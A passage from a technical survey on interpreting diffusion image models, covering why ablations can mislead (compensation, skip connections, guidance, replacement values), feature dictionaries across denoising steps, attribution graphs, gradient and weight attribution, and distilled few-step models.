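The hardest explanation to confirm is that the network does not use the unit, because this requires ruling out the alternatives. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found features in the U-Net's middle block that were active on recognisable things, such as necks or the left edge of the main object, but most interventions on these features had very subtle effects. Guidance is an unlikely reason, because the model runs without classifier-free guidance by default. The network may make little use of the features,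 or other paths through the U-Net may carry the same information, and we cannot tell which from the finished images.

Mazur and colleagues suppressed cat features late, but only in the text stream, so their result is similarly ambiguous. Suppressing the features in both streams at the last two steps would show whether the image stream was preserving the cat.

### Compensation within one pass

The idea that a network can compensate for a missing part within the same forward pass comes mainly from research on language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is its own contribution to the predicted word's score, with all other layers held at their usual outputs. Its *total effect* is the change in that score when the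 researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late layers, which normally lower the score of the predicted word, lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

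McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish two ways an ablation can have no effect. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the unit's contribution, normally u, and f is the rest of the network's contribution. In what they call erasure, f is always −x, so it cancels the unit's contribution and the output is zero with or without the unit. In self-repair, f is zero while the unit works and becomes u when the unit is removed. The output is therefore u with or without the unit, even though the unit supplies all of it in the intact network.

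#### Finding dormant backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) developed a test for backups of this kind. Its main example is the small language model GPT-2 completing a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Three attention heads normally promote the right name. That name's lead over the wrong one was originally 2.57, and removing the three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

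The test measures the effect of ablating a candidate head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the three main heads. An irrelevant head has little effect both times, while a backup has a much larger effect the second time. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on individual heads in the intact network cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head. When they ranked heads by the increase in effect, a true backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact network. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads they had removed.

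#### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were usually active before the ablation, although the word "backup" suggests that they switch on after it. They studied four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal value (λ = 1) to their value for a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each point they measured how much another component r contributed to the correct verdict.

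If r were a dormant backup, its contribution would stay flat and then rise once the main neurons had lost enough of their signal. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the part that does not depend on the main neurons, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to them. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. It works against the main neurons even in the intact network, so weakening them also weakens its opposition. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted most of the variation at held-out values, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

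The evidence covers only a narrow range of behaviour. Apart from the GPT-2 test, it comes from true-or-false verdicts, and the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They leave open whether the rule holds for tasks with longer output.

The distinction affects how to search for compensation. Suppose a counterweight's contribution rises from −1 to −0.2 after an ablation. This offsets the loss by 0.8, but ablating the counterweight now has a smaller effect than before. A search for components whose effect has grown, such as the one by Gong and colleagues, would miss it. Freezing the component at its baseline output would reveal the compensation in either case.

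In a diffusion model, a researcher can test at a single step whether a later layer compensates for an ablated unit. The researcher feeds the saved noisy state back into the network and ablates the unit twice, once with the later layer running normally and once with its output frozen at its value from the unablated run. If the clean prediction moves by 0.1 in the first run and 0.8 in the second, the layer's response cancelled 0.7 of the change. If freezing the layer makes the change smaller, the layer was passing the effect on.

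Whether and how much diffusion models compensate in this way is largely unmeasured. Wu and Summa came closest to measuring this when they suppressed the most attended tokens in layers 6, 12 and 18 at once, to test whether those layers had been compensating for one another. The images still matched their prompts as well as before. This is evidence against compensation among those three layers, but any other layer could still have compensated, and they did not record how other components responded.

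Attention layers have one automatic form of redistribution. The attention weights at each location sum to 1, so blocking one token raises the weights of the others. If the blocked token had 9.5% of the weight, every other token's weight rises by about a tenth.

Compensation and self-correction can also combine. If other layers restored 70% of a unit's contribution and later steps then reduced the missing 30% to 12% of its size, the image would lack only 3.6% of the original contribution.

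### Routes around the ablated unit

A U-Net's skip connections copy activations from its first half directly to its second half, bypassing the middle block. Tinaz and colleagues suspect this is one reason their early layout edits, which targeted the middle block, had to be so strong. Information can also bypass any single block in a diffusion transformer, because each block only adds its output to a running sum, although Tinaz and colleagues expect these models to avoid the problem.

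Ablating the unit doesn't change the activity of a parallel route, as it would with compensation, so freezing that route at its baseline value has no effect. A better test is to replace the skip activations with those from a run that uses the same noisy state but a prompt without the object. The researcher does this with and without the middle-block ablation. If the object disappears only when both routes are changed, either one was enough to produce it.

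#### The two passes of classifier-free guidance

Guidance can hide the effect of an intervention even when the intervention changes both network passes. When Surkov and colleagues added a "tiger texture" feature to both passes of SDXL, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the strength that worked in the prompted pass alone.

This can happen because of how guidance combines the two predictions. If the feature shifts the prompted prediction by d and the unprompted one by d′, the guided prediction moves by (1 + w)d − wd′. With w = 4, the two shifts cancel when d′ is 25% larger than d. Doubling the strength of the intervention roughly doubles both shifts, so they still largely cancel. Surkov and colleagues illustrate this with one feature and do not report the separate shifts, so the cause is uncertain. An experimenter can identify it by recording the prompted, unprompted and guided predictions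 at the intervened step.

Tinaz and colleagues also suspect that the unprompted pass carries information around their edits. The guidance formula gives some reason to doubt this, because shifting only the prompted pass moves the guided prediction more than shifting both passes by the same amount. The skip connections are the more likely reason their edits needed a large strength.

The visible effect of an ablation can also depend on the guidance scale, so one that seems harmless at a low scale may change the image noticeably at a higher one. When Wu and Summa suppressed the most attended tokens at guidance scales of 3, 7.5 and 12, the average LPIPS distance from the baseline image was 0.07, 0.19 and 0.31, respectively.

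### When the score stays the same but the picture changes

Wu and Summa call the most attended tokens *attention sinks*. Removing such tokens can damage the output of language models. In Stable Diffusion 3, nearly all the sinks were text tokens rather than image tokens. The sinks attracted the most attention in the early steps, so Wu and Summa tested whether suppressing them in those steps was especially harmful. The table gives the change in CLIP similarity between image and prompt, from a baseline of 0.3288.

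| Part of the run with suppression | Change in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| First fifth | +0.0006 |
| Middle fifth | −0.0001 |
| Last fifth | +0.0002 |
| Whole run | −0.0007 |

None of these changes reaches the study's equivalence margin of 0.002, but the test used only 32 prompts. In another of the study's experiments of that size, the 95% interval for full suppression ran from −0.0034 to +0.0025, which extends past the margin in both directions. The phase results are therefore too imprecise to establish equivalence. The evidence of equivalence is stronger for suppression over the whole run, because the interval with 553 prompts was −0.0017 to +0.0007, which is within the margin.

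Suppressing one token per head in layer 12 throughout the run did change the images, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.189. In a harsher test on 64 prompts, which blocked the same token in every head, the distance was 0.347. Blocking a random token instead gave 0.053, so the effect depended on which token the researchers blocked. Wu and Summa report only CLIP scores for the separate phases, so it is unclear when in the run the visible changes arise.

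Blocking the sinks had no detectable effect on how well the image matched the prompt, at least as measured by CLIP. A test using a model that answers questions about the image also showed no difference. But a third measure, which predicts human preferences, fell as the researchers blocked more tokens. Compared with random blocking, it was 0.005 lower with ten tokens blocked and 0.020 lower with fifty, while CLIP similarity stayed about the same. The results therefore don't support calling the sinks irrelevant to the image as a whole.

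A presence score can miss large changes too. When Surkov and colleagues tried to delete an object by subtracting its features, the object often moved elsewhere in the image instead. A detector that checks only whether the object is present would not register the move. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a mean score.

### Failures that depend on one head or on many

An ablation may also have little effect because many units perform the same function. *Dominant vs. Dominated* compares cases where a model copies training images with failures where one concept crowds out another. For example, the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" usually produces the castle without the coaster. For each prompt, the researchers ablated every cross-attention head, one at a time, and counted the failure as corrected if ablating any single head fixed it.

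| Failure | Model | Prompts corrected by ablating one head |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 388 of 500 (77.6%) |
| Crowding out | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 136 of 300 (45.3%) |
| Crowding out | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36 of 300 (12.0%) |

Ablating two or three heads in the same layer corrected copying more often but did little for crowding out. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it mainly produced more damaged images, and in 2.1 most images still showed crowding out. The researchers conclude that a few heads are responsible for copying and that many contribute to crowding out.

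The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the two failures have different criteria for success. Trying every head also makes it more likely that one will appear to correct a failure by chance. A prompt qualified for the crowding-out set if at least seven of ten seeds showed the failure, so an ablation that changed the image only as much as a new seed does would sometimes count as a correction. Copied images are nearly the same for every seed, so chance corrections are less likely for them. The true difference between the two failures may therefore be larger than the table shows.

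It is less certain that the heads share the work in the intact network. The pairs and triples were sampled randomly from within one layer, so heads in other layers could have compensated or provided another route. Later steps could also have undone some of the effects. Ablating heads across several layers and measuring the clean prediction at the first step would help separate these possibilities.

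### Unnatural ablation values

The opposite error is to treat a large effect as evidence about a unit when the ablation has only disrupted the network. Whether an ablation does this often depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. *Zero ablation* replaces the activation with zero, *mean ablation* with its average over many images, and *resample ablation* with its value in another run.

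Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 in images with a tree and 8 in matching images without one. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for language models, λ is 1 at an activation of 10 and −1 at 8. The common ablations correspond to very different values of λ.

| Replacement | Activation | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −9 |
| Mean, if half of the images have a tree | 9 | 0 |
| Mean, if a tenth of the images have a tree | 8.2 | −0.8 |
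| Value from another image with a tree | 10 | 1 |
| Value from an image without a tree | 8 | −1 |

Zero ablation changes the activation by five times the difference between its values with and without a tree. If the tree disappears, the cause may be that later layers received a value that never occurred in training. Resampling from another image with a tree leaves the activation at 10, so it produces a null result whatever the channel does. Resampling can also be noisy. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacements for each prompt, and their effects varied considerably.

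In a diffusion model, the mean or resampled value should come from the same denoising step and guidance pass as the value it replaces. Even then, a resampled value can clash with the rest of the image, for instance by putting the edge of a roof in the middle of the sky.

Readers cannot always tell from the word "ablation" which value a study used. *Dominant vs. Dominated* multiplies the scores that determine a head's attention by 0.00001. This makes the scores almost equal, so the head averages over all the text tokens instead of outputting zero. In the same study, factors up to 0.1 corrected nearly the same share of images. But unless the original scores are large, all these factors produce almost uniform attention, so the comparison provides little evidence about what would happen if the head's output were zero.

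Comparing several replacement values is a more informative check. If zero ablation removes trees but mean and resampled values do not, the removal is weak evidence that the unit promotes trees. It also helps to check unrelated objects, because an ablation that removes trees, cars and windows together has probably damaged the image in general. *Dominant vs. Dominated* puts badly degraded images in a separate category, so general damage does not count as a correction.

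Experiments with dictionary features can also produce false effects because sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction can alter the image even if no feature is changed. Surkov and colleagues and Tinaz and colleagues avoid this by editing the original activation directly. Mazur and colleagues compute the edited layer's output with a transcoder, which also makes errors. With such a method, the baseline for a feature's effect should use the same transcoder with the feature at its normal value.

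## Attribution methods that follow a unit across denoising steps

Ablating units one at a time measures each unit's effect on the image, but it doesn't show how the network computes the unit's activation. A full scan also takes millions of network passes, while methods that use recorded activations and gradients need far fewer. But any method that covers several denoising steps depends on an assumption about what counts as the same unit at different steps.

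### Whether a unit is the same at every step

Channel 65 has the same weights at step 3 and step 40, but the network processes it differently. Many diffusion transformers use the noise level to compute scale, shift and gate values for each layer. The scale and shift alter the layer's input, and the gate multiplies its output before the block adds it to the running sum. If the gate is 0.1 at one step and 0.5 at another, the same neuron activation contributes five times as much at the second step.

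The same channel may respond to different content at two denoising steps, or respond to the same content but have different effects. A researcher can check what the channel responds to by comparing the image regions that activate it at each step, and check its effects by ablating it at each step and comparing the changes in the model's prediction of the clean image.

In some models, the weights also differ between steps. For eDiff-I, a text-to-image model described in 2022, Nvidia trained one network and then specialised copies of it for different ranges of noise. Alibaba's Wan2.2, an open video model released in 2025, uses one network for the noisy steps and another for the cleaner ones. In such models, a channel is used only during part of the run. Ablating it "at every step" means ablating it only at the steps its network handles, and the channel with the same number in another network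 may do something else.

### Three ways to build a feature dictionary

Whether an SAE feature counts as the same unit across denoising steps depends on the dictionary. Tinaz and colleagues treat features at different steps as separate units. They trained 18 dictionaries, one for each combination of three denoising steps, three U-Net blocks and two guidance passes. Each dictionary learns to reconstruct what one block adds to the activations, using generations from 200,000 prompts.

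One method gives a feature an object's label if the feature's active area and the object's mask have an intersection over union above 0.5. It then matches features between denoising steps by the meaning of their labels, which it represents with an average word vector for each feature.

Separate dictionaries can capture features that exist only early or only late. But matching features between dictionaries always returns a nearest feature, even if no real counterpart exists, and two features that both activate on beaches may affect the image differently. The dictionaries are also used on more steps than they were fitted to. Tinaz and colleagues trained the early dictionary on the first step alone and used it for interventions over the first 40% of the run.

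#### One dictionary for all steps

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained each dictionary on activations from all 50 steps of a deterministic sampler. They wanted to stop a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on 20 kinds of object and 50 styles, from generating chosen objects and styles. They trained one dictionary on a U-Net block for objects and another on a different block for styles, each with 20,480 features. Each training example was the activation vector at one image location, without its position or step, taken only from the prompted pass.

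Feature 500 then has the same direction and activation rule at every step, so a researcher can read its activations directly as a time profile. In one test, Cywiński and Deja tried to identify an image's style from feature activations in the unprompted pass. Accuracy began to rise at about the 30th of 100 steps, later than for objects. The dictionary also worked on these 100-step runs, although its training runs had 50 steps.

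A shared dictionary does not guarantee that an experiment intervenes on the same feature throughout. Cywiński and Deja select features separately at each step, using the score

score = (feature's share of all activation on images with the concept) − (its share on other images).

A feature with 3% of the activation on cat images and 0.1% on others scores 0.029. The method selected one feature per step for a style and an average of 1.9 per step for an object, but the features selected at step 10 may differ from those at step 60. Removing a style this way succeeded in 96.8% of images, which shows that a few features per step are enough, but not that the same feature represents the style throughout the run.

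The strength of the intervention also changes with the step. The method multiplies a selected activation by a negative constant times the feature's average activation on the concept at that step. With a constant of −1, an activation of 1 becomes −0.5 at a step where the average is 0.5, and −2 at a step where the average is 2. If the method worked better at the step with the higher average, the cause could be the timing or the larger change in activation.

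Sharing a dictionary across steps also reduces accuracy. The two dictionaries leave 18% and 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained. An average over all steps could hide a much worse fit at some of them, which would make a feature appear to fade when the dictionary just fits badly. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains a dictionary with concept labels, argues that without such labels, one concept may be spread over several features. A time profile for one of those features would then describe only part of the concept.

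#### A dictionary that receives the timestep

Conditioning the dictionary on the timestep is a compromise between these designs. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained one dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, on 80,000 pairs of prompts and images. Before looking for features, the dictionary adjusts each activation x according to the timestep t:

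x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t).

The adjustment starts from the transformer's own scale and shift values. It reduced the squared reconstruction error on held-out data by 17%, from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and made training converge faster. Huang and colleagues collect activations by adding noise to real images instead of recording generations. The resulting noisy states therefore lack the errors that accumulate in a real run, and an ablation moves the run's state further from those noisy states.

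The dictionary's adjustment complicates comparisons between steps because a feature can switch off even when the network's activation has not changed. Suppose a feature is active when its adjusted input exceeds 0.8. An activation of 1 turns it on at a step where the multiplier is 1, but not at a step where the multiplier is 0.5. Researchers can check for this by processing activations from one step with the dictionary's settings for another. If the feature reappears, the adjustment caused the apparent change.

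To measure how much this conditioning contributes, Mazur and colleagues retrained their transcoders for two layers without it. In the image stream, the accuracy for a given number of active features barely changed. In the text stream, the error doubled in one layer, and the other layer needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. The benefit for image features may therefore be too small to justify the extra complication, at least in a four-step model.

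### How one feature activates another

A dictionary lists which features are active but doesn't explain why. Mazur and colleagues address this with attribution graphs, a method first developed for language models. They study FLUX.1[schnell], in which the text and image streams are separate in the first 19 blocks and joined in the other 38. They trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each.

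A transcoder imitates a block's feed-forward layer, the part that processes each location separately. It applies the timestep adjustment above and then computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x_mod + b_enc), output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most entries of z are zero and the rest are feature activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the layer's output. An ordinary SAE reconstructs activations at one place, so it doesn't explain the nonlinear layer between two SAE features. A transcoder replaces that layer with a sum over features.

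#### The local replacement model

The rest of the network is still nonlinear. Mazur and colleagues remove the nonlinearity for one prompt, seed and denoising step at a time, by running the network once and storing intermediate values. They then make three substitutions:

- Normalisation layers keep dividing by the stored numbers.
- Attention layers keep the stored attention weights, so each location draws on the others in fixed proportions.
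- Each feed-forward layer becomes its transcoder plus the stored error, meaning whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

On the stored input, the output is unchanged apart from rounding. But as long as the same features stay active, every later quantity is now a weighted sum of earlier ones.

The researcher picks a target feature at one location, such as a feature for red areas. Let h be its value before ReLU. The contribution of an earlier feature to h is

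A = z · (g ⊙ gate)ᵀ f,

where z is the earlier feature's activation, f is its output direction, and g is the gradient of h with respect to the running sum just after the earlier block. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication number by number. If the earlier feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of it raises h by 0.5, its contribution is 2. One backward pass gives the contributions of all earlier features, and these, together with those of the stored errors and the inputs, add up exactly to h minus a constant.

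Repeating the calculation for the most important contributors, and then for their contributors, produces a graph. Mazur and colleagues allow 1,000 backward passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU. They merge copies of a feature at different locations and remove weak contributors. About 310 nodes typically remain for image-stream targets.

#### What the graphs add to activation rankings

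The contributions have signs, so a graph can reveal units that inhibit a concept. In a graph for a cat feature, a text feature that was active on the word "dog" had many negative links. On dog prompts, reversing this text feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 1 of 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images. The combined test used weaker settings than the separate ones, so the comparison changes more than one variable. Still, a search for features active on cats would not have found this text feature.

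Mazur and colleagues ran a more controlled test on objects that the model wrongly draws in their usual colour, such as a stop sign that was meant to be white but comes out red. They suppressed the feature for red areas along with three other features, and varied only how they chose those three. Each row of the table gives results for 240 images.

| How the three features were chosen | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
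|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| No additional features | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over joint activity in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant. Its advantage in preserving the object depends on one annotator's labels, and was smaller and not significant when a vision-language model judged the images. The evidence for the graphs is stronger on the 50-step model FLUX.1[dev]. Among images that the vision-language model judged red before the intervention, the graph's features produced the requested colour in 81.9% and destroyed 7.2% of the objects. The corresponding figures for joint activity were 62.7% and 31.3%.

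Mazur and colleagues also checked the graphs by ablating features in the original network. For each of 86 graphs, they ablated 30 important features one at a time and measured the change in the others. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. So the graphs are useful for choosing which features to test, but too imprecise to replace the tests. In the final graphs for image targets, features account for only 46% of h beyond the constant, and errors account for another 30%.

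### Graphs at successive steps

To follow the computation through a generation, Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image-stream targets at each of the four steps and added up the absolute contributions from the text stream. They repeated this on FLUX.1[dev] and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, which generates in 40 steps, choosing steps with matching amounts of noise. "Noise" in the table is the proportion of noise in the flow-matching mixture, so 1 is pure noise.

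| Noise | FLUX.1[schnell], text share | FLUX.1[dev], text share | Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, text share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

In the two FLUX models, most of the fall in text share happens before the noise reaches 0.75. FLUX.1[dev] starts lower than FLUX.1[schnell], largely because six of its 20 target features were barely active at the first step. The other 14 started at 88.2%, close to the FLUX.1[schnell] figure. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text share falls more slowly, and much of it comes directly from the prompt's input vectors instead of from text features. A window late enough to miss the text features of a FLUX model may therefore still capture the prompt's influence in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

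The text share can fall even if the text's contribution stays the same. If text contributes 9 at both steps while the image stream's contribution grows from 1 to 81, the text share falls from 90% to 10%. Interventions are needed to distinguish this from a real loss of text influence. In FLUX.1[schnell], late suppression fails to remove cats, which suggests that the text features do lose influence.

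The shares also omit the text's effect at earlier steps, because each graph treats the current noisy latent as a given input. By the fourth step, that latent contains a cat because of the prompt, but the graph attributes the latent's contribution to the image stream. The 5.4% therefore measures the text's share within the fourth pass, not its share of responsibility for the finished picture.

The main limit of the method for a diffusion model is that each graph covers only one step. It describes how one feature becomes active at that step, and no link runs from a feature at step 1 to a feature at step 2. Joining the graphs would require tracing the latent at step 2 back through the sampler to the output of step 1, and from there to the features. In FLUX, that route runs through three more two-stream blocks and the 38 joint blocks, for which Mazur and colleagues have no transcoders in their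 graphs. The method also holds attention weights fixed, so it misses how a feature changes where the network attends, which may be the reason the feature matters.

### Gradients through the whole run

Gradients can supply the missing link between steps. Let r_i be a unit's activation at step i and s a smooth score for the concept in the finished image. By the chain rule,

∂s/∂r_i = (∂s/∂x_final) · M_N · … · M_{i+1} · (1 − σ_next/σ) · ∂D_i/∂r_i.

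The factors, from right to left, represent the unit changing the clean prediction D_i, the sampler moving the state by a fraction of that change, and each later step multiplying the displacement by M = (σ_next/σ) I + (1 − σ_next/σ) J, the same bracketed term used earlier to describe self-correction. Setting the unit to zero at step i should change the score by about −r_i · ∂s/∂r_i.

A single backward calculation gives this estimate for every unit at every step. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a 50-step run with its backward calculation takes about as much as 150 forward passes. For 100 prompt–seed pairs, that is about 15,000 forward passes, compared with 163 million for the exhaustive channel scan.

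The difficulty is memory, because calculating gradients requires the intermediate activations of all 50 passes. If one pass needs 8 GB for them, the whole run needs 400 GB. The usual remedy, gradient checkpointing, stores only the latent between steps and recomputes each pass when its gradients are needed. A 64 × 64 latent with four channels takes 32 KB at 16-bit precision, so memory use falls to just over 8 GB. Recomputation raises the total computation to about 200 passes per run. With a stochastic sampler, the researcher also has to store or regenerate the noise draws.

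#### Where the linear estimate fails

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but an ablation is usually a larger one. In the two-point example, pushing every state up by 0.1 at σ = 1 flipped 2.4% of the deterministic runs. But the gradient is zero for any run that does not start exactly at the boundary, because a very small push leaves its result unchanged. With a finite number of steps, the gradient is very large in a narrow band around the boundary and close to zero elsewhere. If a sample of 100 seeds contains no run in that band, as may happen, the unit appears to have no effect. If one run falls in the band, it dominates the average.

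Gradient estimates are also inaccurate for units whose activity carries over between steps. In the earlier example of such a unit, the single-step effects summed to 10, but ablating it at all three steps removed only 6. A linear estimate for several steps is the sum of the single-step estimates, so it would predict 10.

One improvement is to reduce the unit gradually from its normal value to zero and average the gradients along the way. With ten intermediate values, this takes about 2,000 passes per pair, and the units being tested have to be reduced together. It works well when the image changes smoothly, but if the image changes abruptly at a threshold, all ten points may miss the jump. The simplest check is to actually ablate some units with high estimates and some with low ones, since testing only the high ones would not reveal units the method missed.

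### Attribution to individual weights

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, avoid the long chain of gradients by scoring single passes. Their units are individual weights, which are the same number at every step. For an image of a concept, they add noise, run the network with the concept's prompt and with an empty one, and measure how much the two noise predictions differ:

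J = E‖ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, empty)‖².

The average covers images, noise draws and timesteps. The score of a weight w is w · ∂J/∂w, a linear estimate of how much J would fall if w were set to zero. Nguyen and colleagues tested the estimate by removing small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes in J correlated well with the actual ones. The effect of a linear change is harder to estimate for the highest-scoring weights than for random ones, so the more important test is how removing the highest-scoring weights affects images.

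In Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing the 0.1% of feed-forward weights with the highest scores for an object reduced the share of images in which a classifier recognised that object from 78.2% to 1.8%, averaged over ten kinds of object. The classifier's accuracy on the other nine objects fell from 78.2% to 71.2%. Removing cross-attention weights instead was much less selective, with accuracy falling to 25.4% on the target and 42.3% on the others.

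Some weights had negative scores under a related objective. Removing them raised the share of images with a recognisable cassette player from 7.2% to 27.6%. So the network contains weights that make a concept less likely to appear, much like the suppressor in Mazur and colleagues' graphs.

These scores don't include timing. A weight that promotes trees early and suppresses them late may have a score near zero. Nguyen and colleagues leave attribution to particular stages for future work. A researcher could start by calculating J separately for several noise ranges and removing the weights only at the corresponding steps. But J measures the immediate effect on a single prediction and does not include self-correction, so only complete runs can establish what remains in the image.

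### Bias from averaging over timesteps

An average over timesteps can also favour some timesteps by accident. Xie and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* when estimating which training images had influenced a generated one. Gradient size varied strongly with the timestep, so training images whose scores came from timesteps with large gradients appeared influential for many unrelated outputs. Normalising the gradients reduced the bias.

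The same can happen to units. If a weight's contribution is 0.1 at nine timesteps and −5 at a tenth, the average is −0.41, although the weight promotes the concept at nine of the ten. Switching the output from noise predictions to clean predictions would have a similar effect. Because J squares the difference between predictions, the switch would multiply each noise level's contribution by σ². The contribution at σ = 10 would grow by a factor of 10,000 relative to the contribution at σ = 0.1, which could reorder the units completely.

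A researcher can avoid much of this by reporting a score for each timestep and ranking units within that timestep. Normalising the scores gives a timestep that hardly affects the image as much weight as a decisive one. A researcher who needs a single number should weight the contributions by how much of a change at each step reaches the finished image.

In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute images to training data using the whole profile of activation changes across denoising steps. They compare pairs of inputs that differ in one factor, such as style, at the same noisy state, and record the direction and size of the change in the network's internal activations at successive steps. This improved on earlier attribution methods in tests with objects, combinations and styles. A similar record for units would distinguish a channel that acts early from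 one that acts late, even if their average scores were equal.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether the question concerns one pass or the whole run.

| Question | Method to start with | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does the network have at one noise level? | A separate dictionary for that level | Reconstruction error at that level |
| When is a particular feature active? | A shared dictionary | Reconstruction error at each step |
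| Why is a feature active at a given step? | An attribution graph | Ablating its main contributors in the original network |
| Which channels or heads affect the finished image, and when? | Gradients through the whole run | Ablating units with high and low estimates |
| Which weights can be removed to erase a concept? | Weight scores for several noise ranges | Complete runs with other concepts as well |

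These methods can be combined. A researcher studying how a model generates trees could find candidate features with a shared dictionary, use gradients to estimate the steps at which each one matters, and ablate a few of them to confirm their effects. A graph at those steps would then show which earlier features in the same pass activate those features.

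## Whether few-step distilled models are as easy to dissect as GANs

Most of the difficulties so far arise because a diffusion model runs its network many times. Some diffusion models need only one to four runs. These are made by *distillation*, in which a many-step model, the teacher, helps train a faster one, the student, which usually starts from the teacher's weights. If a one-step student works like a GAN, a researcher could dissect it with the GAN method and then check whether the results also hold for the teacher.

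### How distillation removes steps

The student has to learn to go directly from noise to a sharp image. It can't do this by copying the teacher's first prediction of the clean image, because at a high noise level that prediction is a blurred average of many images. In progressive distillation, the student learns to do in one step what the teacher does in two, then serves as the teacher for the next student, so each round halves the number of steps.

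*A Decomposable Probe for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (Mu, 2026) groups newer distillation methods by training objective. Consistency distillation trains the student to return the same image from every point on a denoising path. Distribution matching requires the student's images to resemble the teacher's as a collection, but not one by one. Adversarial distillation combines a GAN-style discriminator with a loss that depends on the teacher. SDXL Turbo, distilled from SDXL this way, generates images in one to four steps. *eDMD* (2026) compares four-step students with newer teachers, including FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image, that take 28 to 50 steps.

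A discriminator alone can even be enough to turn a diffusion model into a one-step generator. In *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, Zheng and Yang (2025) continued training a CIFAR-10 diffusion network purely as a GAN generator. After 5 million training images, its Fréchet inception distance was 1.66. When they froze the convolutional layers, which hold 85.8% of the weights, the distance was 1.54. They conclude that diffusion training had already given the network most of what a one-step generator needs.

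### What a one-step student has in common with a GAN

With a single step, the noise level drops from its highest value to zero, so the clean prediction is the finished latent. An ablation has no intermediate state to disturb, and no later step can correct the change. SDXL Turbo also runs without classifier-free guidance by default. Each unit therefore has one activation at each location, as in a GAN.

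Four-step students also take much less compute to study than their teachers. Ablating each of 1,280 channels, one step at a time, for 100 prompt–seed pairs takes 1.28 million passes, compared with 163 million for a 50-step model. Testing each channel on all 15 possible sets of steps takes 3.3 million passes if the researcher reuses saved states, which is about two days at the speed assumed earlier.

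But a one-step U-Net does not divide as cleanly as the generators in GAN Dissection, where the whole image passes through a single feature map r. In the U-Net,

r = h(z, c) and x = f(r, s, c),

where c is the prompt and s stands for the activations that skip connections carry past the cut. Zeroing units in r leaves s and c intact, and both may contain the information that the ablation was meant to remove.

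The student also has to do in one pass what the teacher does in many. In the two-point example, the teacher's clean prediction at σ = 14.6 is close to 0 for almost any starting noise, and the choice between −1 and +1 comes in later steps. A one-step student has to output −1 or +1 in its only step. If it reproduces the teacher's deterministic results, it turns a starting state of −0.05 into −1 and one of +0.05 into +1. Its layers therefore have to enlarge a small difference that the teacher enlarges over many steps. An early layer's influence on the image may still shrink or grow, but because of later layers rather than later steps.

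### Features from a single step

The U-Net of SDXL Turbo has 11 transformer blocks that take the prompt as input. Surkov and colleagues ablated each block's contribution for five prompts and selected the four blocks that seemed to affect the images most. For each of the four, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the block's contributions during one-step generation from 1.5 million prompts. Each contribution is a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, so each autoencoder had 384 million training vectors. Each autoencoder uses the same dictionary of 5,120 features at every location in the grid.

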